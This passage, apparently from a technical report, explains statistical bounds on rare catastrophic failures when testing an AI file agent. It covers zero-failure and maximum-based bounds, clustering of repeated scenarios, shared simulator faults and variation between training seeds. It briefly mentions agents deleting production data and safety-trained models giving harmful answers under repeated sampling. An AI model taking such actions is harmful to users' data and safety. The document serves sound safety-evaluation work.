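With 1,000 runs, the testers can be 95% confident that the largest observed loss, 2 gigabytes, exceeds the 99.7th percentile of losses, which means that no more than 0.30% of runs lose more than 2 gigabytes. This is the same as the zero-failure bound, with "failure" defined as a loss greater than the largest one observed.

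The bound is valid even though the failure threshold is chosen from the results, which would normally invalidate it, because the formula treats the maximum as random. The bound is wrong only when all 1,000 runs fall below the 99.7th percentile, which happens 5% of the time. But the testers must decide before the test to use the largest value.

They could also commit to the second-largest loss, or the fifth. The binomial formula for one or more failures then applies, so at most 0.47% of runs exceed the second-largest loss and 0.63% the third-largest. *Probabilistic risk bounds* notes that lower-ranked values give steadier estimates but require more runs. For example, covering the 95th percentile takes 93 runs with the second-largest value, compared with 59 with the largest. Because ranks are whole numbers, the confidence is rarely exactly 95%. For the 99th percentile, the sixth-largest of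 1,000 losses gives 93.4% confidence and the fifth-largest gives 97.1%, so the testers have to use the fifth and accept a limit slightly more extreme than they need. Another formula wouldn't avoid this, because only ranked values can provide tolerance limits valid for every distribution, according to a proof by Robbins cited in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*.

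Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, object to relying so heavily on the maximum because it changes from one test to the next. They drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from the same skewed distribution. The largest value in a sample ranged from 22 to 132, although each maximum was an equally valid 95% confidence limit for the 95th percentile. They also complain that engineers quote only one confidence level and percentile, when the same 59 runs support infinitely many such pairs, including 70% confidence for the 98th percentile.

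An alternative to using the worst observed outcome is to fix a safety limit in advance, count the runs that stay within it, and compute a binomial bound. This works better when the company knows what loss it can't tolerate. It can also cover several kinds of harm, which have no single maximum. In one example, each of 100 runs produced two results, each with its own limit. Two runs broke the first limit and two others broke the second. With 95% confidence, each limit would hold in at least 93.8% of runs, but the share in which both held could be as low as 91.1%.

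### The chance of a new record

The company also wants to know whether the deployment will produce something worse than the simulation did. Suppose n simulated runs and m later runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their outcomes is equally likely. Independent runs from one unchanging population meet this condition. The worst of all n + m outcomes is then equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it is among the later runs is

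m / (n + m).

The same argument from ranks underlies conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error guarantees to a model's predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes these methods.

For the file agent, the next run has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being worse than every simulated run. The chance that at least one run is worse is 50% over the next 1,000 runs and 99.9% over the planned 1,000,000 tasks. The formula assumes continuous severities, so that no two outcomes tie for worst. Ties can only lower the chance of a strictly worse outcome. For example, if one simulated run had wiped everything the agent could reach, no later run could be worse.

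The 99.9% is the same whether the agent loses a few temporary files or destroys databases, so a new record during deployment is not by itself a sign that the simulation was faulty or that the agent has changed. The company should expect about 1,000 tasks to lose more than 2 gigabytes and can be 95% confident that the number won't be much above 3,000. Those figures assume that employees' tasks resemble the test scenarios, which nobody has checked.

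It is also very hard to predict how many later tests will exceed the original maximum. Pál and Makai show that if testers repeat a test of the same size k times, the number of repeats that exceed it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to k. The file agent's deployment amounts to 1,000 repeats of the original 1,000-task test. The worst loss could exceed 2 gigabytes in nearly all of these repeats or in only a few, depending on whether 2 gigabytes was a low or high maximum for a test of that size.

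The testers would need 19 simulated runs for every deployed run, or 19 million in total, to have a 95% chance that the deployment produces nothing worse than the simulation. This is fewer than the roughly 60 million clean runs needed earlier to show a 95% chance of no deletions, because the record rule averages over lucky and unlucky tests, whereas the earlier calculation also required 95% confidence in the bound.

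### How much worse the next record could be

None of this limits how large the next record loss could be. Suppose agent A never loses more than 3 gigabytes on a task, and agent B behaves exactly like A except that it loses L gigabytes on one task in 100,000, chosen at random. A test of B with 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing every such task, and its results would then look exactly like A's, whether L is 50 or 50 million. Over a million tasks, B would lose L gigabytes about ten times.

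A wide safety margin in the test therefore doesn't lower the bound unless testers add an assumption. Suppose the company could survive any loss up to 50 gigabytes. The bound on the share of runs that lose more than that is 0.30% whether the worst simulated run lost 2 gigabytes or 49. Most people would feel safer with 2 because they assume that losses become steadily rarer as they get larger. Extreme value statistics makes this assumption explicit and uses it to extrapolate. The assumption is questionable for a file agent. An agent that deletes the wrong folder loses everything in it, and the folder one level up might hold a thousand times as much.

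Even when the range of outcomes is small and fixed, a short test often misses the worst one. Pál and Makai imagined a device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which broke a safety limit, three of them severely. They simulated the standard 59-run test 100 times. In 55 of those tests, every sampled state was within the safety limit, and only five tests included the worst state. With 458 runs per test, only one test in 100 included no violations, but 73 still missed the worst state.

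### Why average severity needs a known maximum

The 1,000 results alone also can't give a company a reliable bound on the average loss per task, which would at least help it budget for losses. Agent B's average is about L/100,000 gigabytes higher than A's, so if L is 50 million, B loses about 500 gigabytes more per task on average. A formula that uses only the 1,000 results can't distinguish between the two agents.

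This becomes a proof that no useful formula exists. Suppose a formula turns n severities into an upper bound U on the average, and U is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite average. Pick any number M and any agent A. Construct an agent B that copies A except with a tiny probability ε on each run, when it loses enough to push its average above M. All n of B's runs match A's with probability (1 − ε)^n. A value of U below M is wrong for B, so it can occur at most 5% of the time, which means that

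(1 − ε)^n × P(U < M when testing A) ≤ 5%.

Because ε can be arbitrarily small, U can fall below M at most 5% of the time for A too. This holds for every M, however large, so the formula must return infinity at least 95% of the time, even for an agent that never loses any data.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that their theorem still applies when testers decide how long to continue based on what they have seen. The theorem also rules out a bound on the variance and on the largest possible outcome. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites the theorem to explain why inference about an average needs some restriction on the possible distributions.

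Software that follows the theorem reports infinite upper limits. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 simulations to estimate the average number of draws in a coupon-collecting process. Their estimate was 12.90, with a confidence interval from 11.82 to infinity. Without a known maximum, simulation runs can put a lower limit on an average but not an upper one.

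*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to assume that every outcome lies in a known finite range. Estimates of failure probability already meet that condition because each run counts as 0 or 1.

For the file agent, the known maximum could be the amount of data it has permission to delete, say 10,000 gigabytes. With 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of runs lose more than 2 gigabytes, and those runs lose at most 10,000. The average loss is therefore at most

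2 + 0.003 × 10,000 = 32 gigabytes per task.

The simulated average was probably a few megabytes, and 30 of the 32 gigabytes come from the size of the storage. If the company halves the storage the agent can reach, the bound falls to 17 gigabytes. Doubling the number of runs would lower it by the same amount, provided no run showed a larger loss, but changing permissions is likely to cost less.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases, has a more severe form of the same problem. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derived an upper bound that many researchers use. As restated in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025), the bound requires a known maximum, which the formula treats as one more observation above the largest real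 one. For the worst 1% of the file agent's runs, the simple argument above limits the average loss to about 3,000 gigabytes. For the worst 0.1%, the limit is the full 10,000, because the test can't rule out that all of those runs wipe everything.

Budde and colleagues obtain finite CVaR limits without a known maximum, but they average over the lowest outcomes of a quantity that can't go below zero. Their method suits rewards, where zero is the worst possible score, but not losses with no known maximum. For those losses, testers have to assume something about the tail, such as the limit on its moments that *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) uses for heavy-tailed outcomes.

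### Bounding the whole distribution

Percentiles are easier, because a tiny share of enormous losses barely moves them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, bounds all of them at once. Let F(x) be the true share of runs with severity at or below x, and let F̂(x) be the share observed in n independent runs. With probability at least 1 − α,

F(x) ≥ F̂(x) − √(ln(1/α) / (2n)) for every x.

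For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If 2% of the simulated runs lost more than 100 megabytes, the testers can say that at most 5.9% of all runs do. The same margin applies to other thresholds, such as 10 megabytes or 1 gigabyte, even if the testers choose them after seeing the results, because the 95% confidence covers all thresholds together.

This flexibility makes the bound loose in the tail. At 2 gigabytes, DKW's upper bound on the share of worse runs is 3.9%, 13 times the 0.30% bound from the maximum. The margin is the same at every severity, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed share fluctuates most. Over 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of that share is 1.6 percentage points at the median but only 0.1 at the 99.9th percentile. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, compared with twice as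 many for the bound from the maximum, so DKW would need about 166,000 runs to reach 0.30%.

When the maximum possible loss is known, DKW also gives a bound on the average. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) describes the method, which uses the worst distribution that fits within the margin. In that distribution, 3.9% of the file agent's runs lose all 10,000 gigabytes, so the bound on the average is about 387 gigabytes instead of 32.

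Bounds on the whole distribution are most useful when runs are few and the concern is ordinary poor performance. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues applied them to robots that learn from human demonstrations, which researchers often test with fewer than 50 physical runs. They used an exact calculation that always gives tighter bounds than DKW, especially for small samples. To check it, they changed the colours of objects and surroundings in five simulated tasks and computed 100 separate bounds per task, each from 40 runs. The nominal 95% bounds held in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the task. Without a bound, the raw results of 40 runs were too optimistic about half the time.

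It was hard to predict which changes would affect the robots. A lime-green can and a beige floor badly hurt one robot's performance, while another robot coped with a blue cube. In a physical test, a robot had to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts with no other red object in view, but in only 4 of 50 with one. The 95% lower bounds on its success rate were 64% and 3.5%. Fifty runs per condition are easily enough to establish a difference this large, but rare disasters are harder to bound. With 40 runs, the DKW margin is 19 percentage points, and even with a bound based on the worst observed outcome, 7% of runs could still be worse than anything observed.

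All of these methods assume independent runs, but tests like the file agent's repeat the same scenarios. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by bounding the agent's average performance on each sampled task, then applying an argument from ranked values across tasks. This gives a guarantee of the form "with 99% confidence, the agent's average performance reaches this level on at least this share of new tasks". In simulated navigation and walking tasks, every guarantee was correct when checked against 10 million further runs per environment.

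The guarantee concerns average performance on a task, so an agent can meet it and still sometimes fail badly. Schnitzer and colleagues consider that acceptable for a warehouse robot that occasionally slips, but it is less comforting for an agent that might delete a database. The guarantee also requires many runs per task. They allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each task's bound, so ten runs of a file scenario without a failure show only that its chance of failure is below 60%. Their grid-world experiment used 1,000 runs per task. They conclude that standard bounds can use only one run from each sampled task when the guarantee is about a single future run, so the file agent's testers could use only 100 of their 1,000 runs.

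## When runs are not independent

If the scenarios are independent of each other, the file agent's bound lies between 0.30%, the bound for 1,000 independent runs, and 3.0%, the bound for 100. The more closely repeated runs of one scenario resemble each other, the closer the bound is to 3.0%.

### What a repeat is worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios, with the rest coming from chance within a scenario. If f(x) is each scenario's own failure probability and p is the average, then for failures

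ρ = Var(f(x)) / [p(1 − p)].

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a scenario that has failed once will fail again on the next run. At ρ = 0.5, for example, a scenario that has led to one deletion has about an even chance of leading to another on the next run.

Suppose testers run every scenario m times. The variance of the overall failure rate is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent runs, because each run is correlated with m − 1 others. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026) credits it to Kish. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of runs. With 10 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the file agent's 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 182 independent ones.

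Effects of this size occur in language model tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for related questions. On MGSM, which puts each of 250 maths problems into ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05, so the 9,622 questions were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

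Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ by running agents up to 64 times per question. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.304 for a GPT-4o agent on the hardest questions to 0.774 for a GPT-5 agent on the easiest. They see a high ρ as desirable because it means the agent behaves consistently. But it also makes rare failures harder to bound, because a consistent agent's tenth attempt at a question adds little information to the first nine. It is easy to count every run as independent by mistake. One formula in their paper divides by the total number of runs, which is correct for a wider population of tasks only if ρ is 0.

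*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. These counts imply a within-case correlation ρ of about 0.37, so the 160 runs gave about as much information as 65 independent runs. The true figure is probably lower, because the 32 cases were 16 tasks, each paired with two simulated users.

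### From effective runs to a bound

Putting 182 runs into the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 1.6% for the file agent. This is only rough, because the design effect describes the variance of a mean. The probability of observing no failures depends on the whole distribution of f(x), and many distributions have the same ρ.

A beta-binomial model specifies that distribution. It assumes that the scenarios' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, give an average of a/(a + b) and a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1). If the parameters sum to 1, ρ is 0.5, and the chance that one scenario gets through ten runs without a failure is

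(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10).

Raising this to the 100th power, for the 100 scenarios, and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives p = 1.0%. The product also shows that a scenario's second run counts as half an independent run, its third as a third, and its tenth as a tenth. A scenario's ten runs together count as 2.93 independent runs, so all 100 scenarios count as 293.

| Assumption about repeats of a scenario | Equivalent independent runs | 95% bound |
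|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| ρ = 0.5: half the risk comes from scenarios that always fail, half is spread evenly | 550 | 0.54% |
| ρ = 0.5: beta-binomial | 293 | 1.0% |
| ρ = 0.5: dangerous scenarios fail half the time, others never | 200 | 1.5% |
| ρ = 0.5: design effect | 182 | 1.6% |
| Each scenario always or never fails (ρ = 1) | 100 | 3.0% |

With the same ρ of 0.5, the bound can be anywhere from 0.54% to 1.5%. The design effect gives a slightly more pessimistic bound than any of these distributions, so it is a reasonable cautious default if ρ is right.

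Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because it has no failures to compare. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) has the same problem, with no related adverse events among 2,424 children who received 10,249 dental treatments. It reports upper bounds of 0.035%, 0.092% and 0.148% for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 between treatments of the same child. These bounds are consistent with counting only the 8,548 treatments after which staff reached a parent. The file agent's testers should likewise leave out any run whose final disk state nobody checked.

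Official practice can be less cautious. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that the effective sample size is undefined when there are no events, so their rule is to use the raw sample size and flag the estimate for review. For the file agent, that would mean treating all 1,000 runs as independent, which is the most optimistic assumption available.

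Testers could instead use the ρ of an outcome that does vary, such as whether the agent completed its task. Mustahsan and colleagues' range of 0.304 to 0.774 would give bounds from 1.1% to 2.4%. But deletions may depend more on the scenario than task completion does, for instance if one confusing folder name causes them all.

Another option is to average over possible correlations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use a Bayesian beta-binomial model with a prior on the sum of the beta parameters. In their simulations of clustered questions, it was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size, but they drew the simulated data from the model the method assumes, which helped it. For the file agent, their priors give a 95% upper limit of about 1.8%.

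### More scenarios or more repeats

Repeating a scenario finds actions that the agent rarely takes in that situation, and adding scenarios finds situations that rarely arise.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sampling the same request repeatedly can uncover. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. But sampling more answers to these requests would not show how the model handles other requests.

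To compare the two uses of a budget, suppose a share s of scenarios is dangerous and the agent fails in a dangerous scenario with probability g on each run. With J scenarios and m runs of each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − [1 − s(1 − (1 − g)^m)]^J.

The table applies this to three agents that all fail once in 1,000 runs on average.

| How the failures arise | 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 10 scenarios, 100 runs each |
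|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situation: 1 scenario in 1,000 always fails | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Mixed: 1 scenario in 100 fails in 10% of runs | 63% | 48% | 9.6% |
| Rare action: every scenario fails in 0.1% of runs | 63% | 63% | 63% |

If a new scenario takes no more resources to run than a repeat, testers should therefore run each scenario only once. They will learn much more than they would from repeats if failures come from rare situations, and no less if failures are rare actions.

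Repeats make sense when scenarios are expensive to write. If writing one costs as much as C runs, the best number of repeats is the m that maximises

[1 − (1 − g)^m] / (C + m).

Suppose C is 10. If dangerous scenarios always fail, one run per scenario is best. If they fail 10% of the time, the best number of runs per scenario is 11, close to what the file agent's testers chose. If they fail 0.1% of the time, the best number is 138. For small g, the best number is roughly √(2C/g). Testers don't know g, so they have to decide which kind of failure they most want to rule out.

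Vets solve the same problem when they test herds for disease. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* gives a sample size of 62 herds, with 9 animals from each, for detecting a virus present in 5% of herds and in 30% of the animals within an infected herd. If 30% of herds were infected, 9 herds would be enough, still with 9 animals from each. Ausvet's *2-Stage surveys for demonstration of freedom*, an online calculator, finds the cheapest such design.

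A surveillance plan in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* shows how easy it is to confuse the two stages. It tests 30 deer in each of 100 areas to detect disease present in 3% of areas and 10% of the animals in those areas. Those targets multiply to an overall prevalence of 0.3%, but the plan gives 0.1%, the rule-of-three bound for 3,000 independent animals.

More scenarios usually also help when the aim is to measure an average. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for an agent to search for answers, using about 34 million tokens for each test design. The design with 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search had a standard error 33% lower than the design with 174 questions and five answers per search, and 12.6% lower than the design with 298 questions and three searches per question.

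Rewording a request may be an easy way to create a new scenario. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), accuracy on a multiple-choice test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across prompts. But Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Prompt wording that barely affects average performance may still matter for rare failures.

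Some methods try to add runs where they are most useful. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) suggests running a small pilot test, then adding runs on the questions whose results varied most. If the pilot produces no failures, the estimated variation is zero for every question, so this method gives no basis for choosing among them. The file agent's testers could instead measure severity and add runs to the scenarios in which data losses varied.

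### Causes shared by every run

Everything so far assumes that different scenarios are independent, but all 1,000 runs used the same simulator, simulated colleague and outcome checker. They also used one agent from one training seed. A weak correlation between all runs can do more damage than a strong one within scenarios. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 runs are worth 91, and no number of further runs would bring the total to 100. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number of observations needed to match n₀ independent ones as

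n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ),

which becomes infinite as n₀ρ approaches 1.

A simulator bug is the simplest case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that testers build a simulator that hides every deletion. Even an agent that deletes data on every run would have at least a 10% chance of a clean record, so no number of clean runs alone can support a useful 95% bound. Splitting the runs between two independently built simulators reduces the chance that both hide deletions to 1%. Leaving aside the correlation within scenarios, the bound is then 0.40%. Testers can also plant known deletions to check that the simulator and checker catch them.

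Podivilov and colleagues found faults shared across runs. One model came last in their ranking largely because an outside provider's software mishandled its commands. The error appeared in 20 of 21 reviews of its runs. Without reading the transcripts, testers could easily have mistaken it for 20 separate signs of a weak agent. In a safety test, the same fault could make an agent look safe, because it can't delete anything if its commands don't run.

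Outages have a similar effect. Ning and colleagues made their main set of runs within 16 minutes, so even a brief service problem could have affected many runs. They kept failed runs in the data and scored them zero, which is sensible for measuring accuracy. For the file agent, however, a run that stopped before the agent touched the disk should not count as a clean run. Spreading the test over several days would make it less likely that one outage affects most of the runs.

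If one language model plays every simulated colleague, it may never give the kind of vague or impatient instruction that leads to a deletion. Using different personas helps less than using different models or real transcripts, because one model's personas can all share the same tendencies.

Using a single language model as judge is another common cause, and asking it again barely helps. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same judge carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Podivilov and colleagues had two models judge the same pairs of runs, with one run in each pair from each judge's own model family. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons, each favouring its own family in 18% and the other's in 5%. Testers can avoid this problem for deletions by checking the disk directly,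 but they may still need a judge for harms that leave no such trace.

### Agents and time steps inside one simulation

Suppose the company puts 50 copies of the file agent on one simulated server and repeats the simulation 20 times without a deletion. The company then has 1,000 agent histories but only 20 independent simulations. The copies share a model, so they may all misread the same folder name. They also read each other's messages and change the same files.

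With 95% confidence, at most 13.9% of such simulations would contain a deletion. Treating the 1,000 histories as independent gives an upper bound of 0.30% on each agent's failure probability, which implies the same 13.9% chance of at least one failure among 50 agents. But the testers can't convert the 13.9% into 0.30% per agent, because if all 50 copies tend to fail together, each agent's failure probability could be nearly as high as 13.9%.

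Counting each time step as a separate run doesn't tighten the bound for a whole task either. If each of the 1,000 original runs had 40 steps, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0075% per step, which adds up to the same 0.30% over a 40-step task. The per-step bound also assumes that steps are independent, but each step starts from the files and text left by earlier ones. Hidden conditions that persist through a run also make it unsafe to multiply probabilities from separate stages.

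### What the bootstrap can't supply

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results with replacement and recalculating the statistic each time. When scenarios are run more than once, testers should use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole scenarios together with all their runs. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this, and Ning and colleagues resampled whole questions 10,000 times. The method suits common outcomes, such as the share of tasks the file agent completes, when there are enough clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, a related method. If the testers wrote their 100 scenarios from ten templates, they may have only ten clusters.

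The bootstrap gives no useful bound on the file agent's deletion rate. Every sample drawn from 1,000 clean runs is also clean, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The clustered standard error is zero too, because every run had the same outcome. Drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't help, because they can only repeat outcomes already seen in the test.

With one observed deletion, the bootstrap interval is wider but still too narrow. The scenario with the deletion appears at most twice in 92% of resamples and at most three times in 98%, so the bootstrap's 95% upper limit is three deletions per 1,000 runs, or 0.3%. The exact bound after one failure is 0.47%, even if all the runs are independent. The bootstrap has the same problem with severity, since no resample can include a loss larger than the 2 gigabytes already observed.

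## Variation between training seeds in reinforcement learning

More scenarios or repeats would tighten the bound for the one file agent the company tested, but they wouldn't show what a second training run with the same recipe would have produced. In reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, a second run can produce a very different agent.

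### How a small difference grows

A training seed fixes the starting values of any new weights, the order of the training tasks and the random choices the agent makes while it practises. A reinforcement learner creates its own examples by acting, so the seed also affects which examples it learns from, whereas a model trained on a fixed set eventually sees the same examples under every seed. If the file agent earns an early reward for compressing an old folder, it will compress more often and get more practice at it. With another seed, it might earn its first reward by deleting duplicates and go on to practise deletion instead. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) notes that a few badly chosen actions early in training can leave an agent permanently stuck with a poor strategy.

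Chan and colleagues found signs of this in training curves from Atari games. The curves behaved more like random walks, in which each shock affects all later values, than like noise around a steady upward trend.

Language models can diverge in a similar way. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, say this is why their model failed to unlearn confident mistakes, since its eight attempts at a task would all make the same mistake. Suppose the file agent asks for permission before deleting in only 5% of its attempts. A group of eight includes at least one such attempt 34% of the time. So on any given task, training could reinforce asking in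 about a third of seeds.

Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce but doesn't show whether the training procedure would work with another seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and adds that a fixed seed might favour some methods over others. Two training runs with the same seed can also differ because of the graphics chips they run on.

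### Five seeds against five

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) give the best-known demonstration of variation between seeds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with an algorithm called TRPO, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared them as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. By the usual standards, that is strong evidence of a difference, even though both groups used the same algorithm. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single split shows that this can happen but not how often.

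When Henderson and colleagues did their study, researchers often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few. The study compared three published implementations of TRPO on the same robot, with the same network design and five seeds each. The average final scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A claim about a training recipe therefore has to specify the implementation as well as the algorithm.

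*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measures how often such false differences arise. Its opening example compares what are presented as two algorithms, with five seeds each, and finds a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both are the same algorithm, DDPG. The paper then repeatedly draws two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five seeds per group, a bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. A version of the t-test came closer to 5% but still exceeded it.

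With too few seeds, a test can also miss a real difference. A power analysis calculates how likely a test is to detect a difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues ran one on two variants of DDPG whose average scores in a five-seed pilot were 3,523 and 4,905. If the true difference was that large, a t-test would have a 51% chance of missing it with five seeds per variant and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0037).

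The number of seeds a test needs depends on how much scores vary between seeds, and a small pilot tends to underestimate that variation. In one of their examples, an unlucky pilot of 5 seeds would lead a researcher to plan for 7 seeds when the test needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot seeds.

Variation between seeds can also be hard to tell apart from variation between runs of one trained agent. Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q\*bert, individual agents trained with one of the algorithms had two clusters of scores, and the average fell between them, where there were few scores. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the seeds. For the file agent, testing one agent thoroughly will reveal the problem if every seed produces an agent that occasionally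 deletes data, but if only some seeds do, testing one agent won't show whether the others delete data.

### Averages that discard the worst seeds

Agarwal and colleagues studied what researchers could reliably conclude from a few seeds. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs to simulate papers with only a few. Median scores varied so much between samples that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs, whereas most papers had used three or five. More runs were often unrealistic, because on the full-length version of the Atari benchmark, even five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

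They therefore recommended methods that get more information from a few runs. One is a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task to produce an interval around the overall score. Another is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest 25%, and averages the rest. It gives much narrower intervals than the median, and a few extreme scores can't determine which algorithm looks best.

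The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing typical performance but bad for finding catastrophes, because it discards the worst quarter of training runs. Suppose the company trains the file agent with ten seeds. Eight of the agents delete production data once in a million runs, and two delete it once in 100. The interquartile mean of these failure probabilities leaves out the two highest and the two lowest, so it is one in a million. The ordinary mean is about 1 in 500, which is the probability that an agent picked at random from the ten deletes production data in a given run.

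Agarwal and colleagues also propose measures that keep the bad runs. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each threshold, so a cluster of failed seeds is visible. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with scores above the target counted as zero shortfall. Either would be a better summary than the interquartile mean for a safety test, although both cover only the seeds that were trained.

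Chan and colleagues measure the bad tail with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score in a chosen worst share of cases. CVaR across training runs averages the final performance of the worst trained agents, which measures the risk of training a bad agent. CVaR across rollouts averages the worst of many runs of one trained agent, which measures the risk that an agent the company already has will perform badly on a given run.

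An algorithm can be more reliable than its rivals during training and still produce agents that perform unreliably. In the robot experiments, the SAC algorithm was one of the two best by median score and beat its closest rival, TD3, on every measure of reliability during training. But the agents both algorithms produced were relatively unreliable from one rollout to the next.

With ten seeds, the worst 5% is half a seed, so an estimate of CVaR at that level is the score of the worst seed. This estimate tends to be too optimistic, because there is a 60% chance that none of the ten seeds comes from the true worst 5%, in which case even the worst observed seed is better than the true CVaR. Chan and colleagues had 30 training runs for each algorithm and robot task, but only five for each algorithm and Atari game. With five runs, any estimate of CVaR that covers the worst 20% or less depends on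 a single run.

Testers also have to choose what to measure for each seed. The researchers used average reward, which can hide rare disasters, as a completion rate can. For the file agent, testers would have to compute CVaR across seeds from each agent's failure probability, which takes many runs per agent to estimate.

### How many seeds could be catastrophic

The zero-failure formula works for seeds as well as runs. Here, a seed counts as catastrophic if the agent it produces deletes production data in at least 1% of runs. If the company trains several seeds independently and tests each agent thoroughly enough to tell whether its seed is catastrophic, each seed is one trial.

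| Training seeds tested | Chance that none is from the worst 5% | 95% bound on the share of catastrophic seeds, if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | under 0.1% | 1% |

With five clean seeds, a typical number in published work, the 95% confidence upper bound on the share of catastrophic seeds is 45%. With ten, it is 26%. The file agent's testers have one clean seed, so their bound is 95%.

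The table assumes that the tests catch every catastrophic seed. If the company divides its 1,000 runs among ten seeds, each agent gets only 100. An agent that deletes data in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing its 100 runs without a deletion, which raises the bound for ten clean seeds from 26% to 41%. For agents that delete data in 0.1% of runs, the same test provides no useful bound, because ten such agents would complete all 1,000 runs without a deletion 37% of the time.

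Training another seed usually takes far more compute than running an existing agent again, so choosing between new seeds and more runs resembles the earlier choice between new scenarios and repeats. Suppose training a seed takes as much compute as 10,000 runs, and a catastrophic seed deletes data in exactly 1% of runs. The way to find a catastrophic seed with the least compute is to run each agent about 460 times before training the next.

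### Seed budgets for language models

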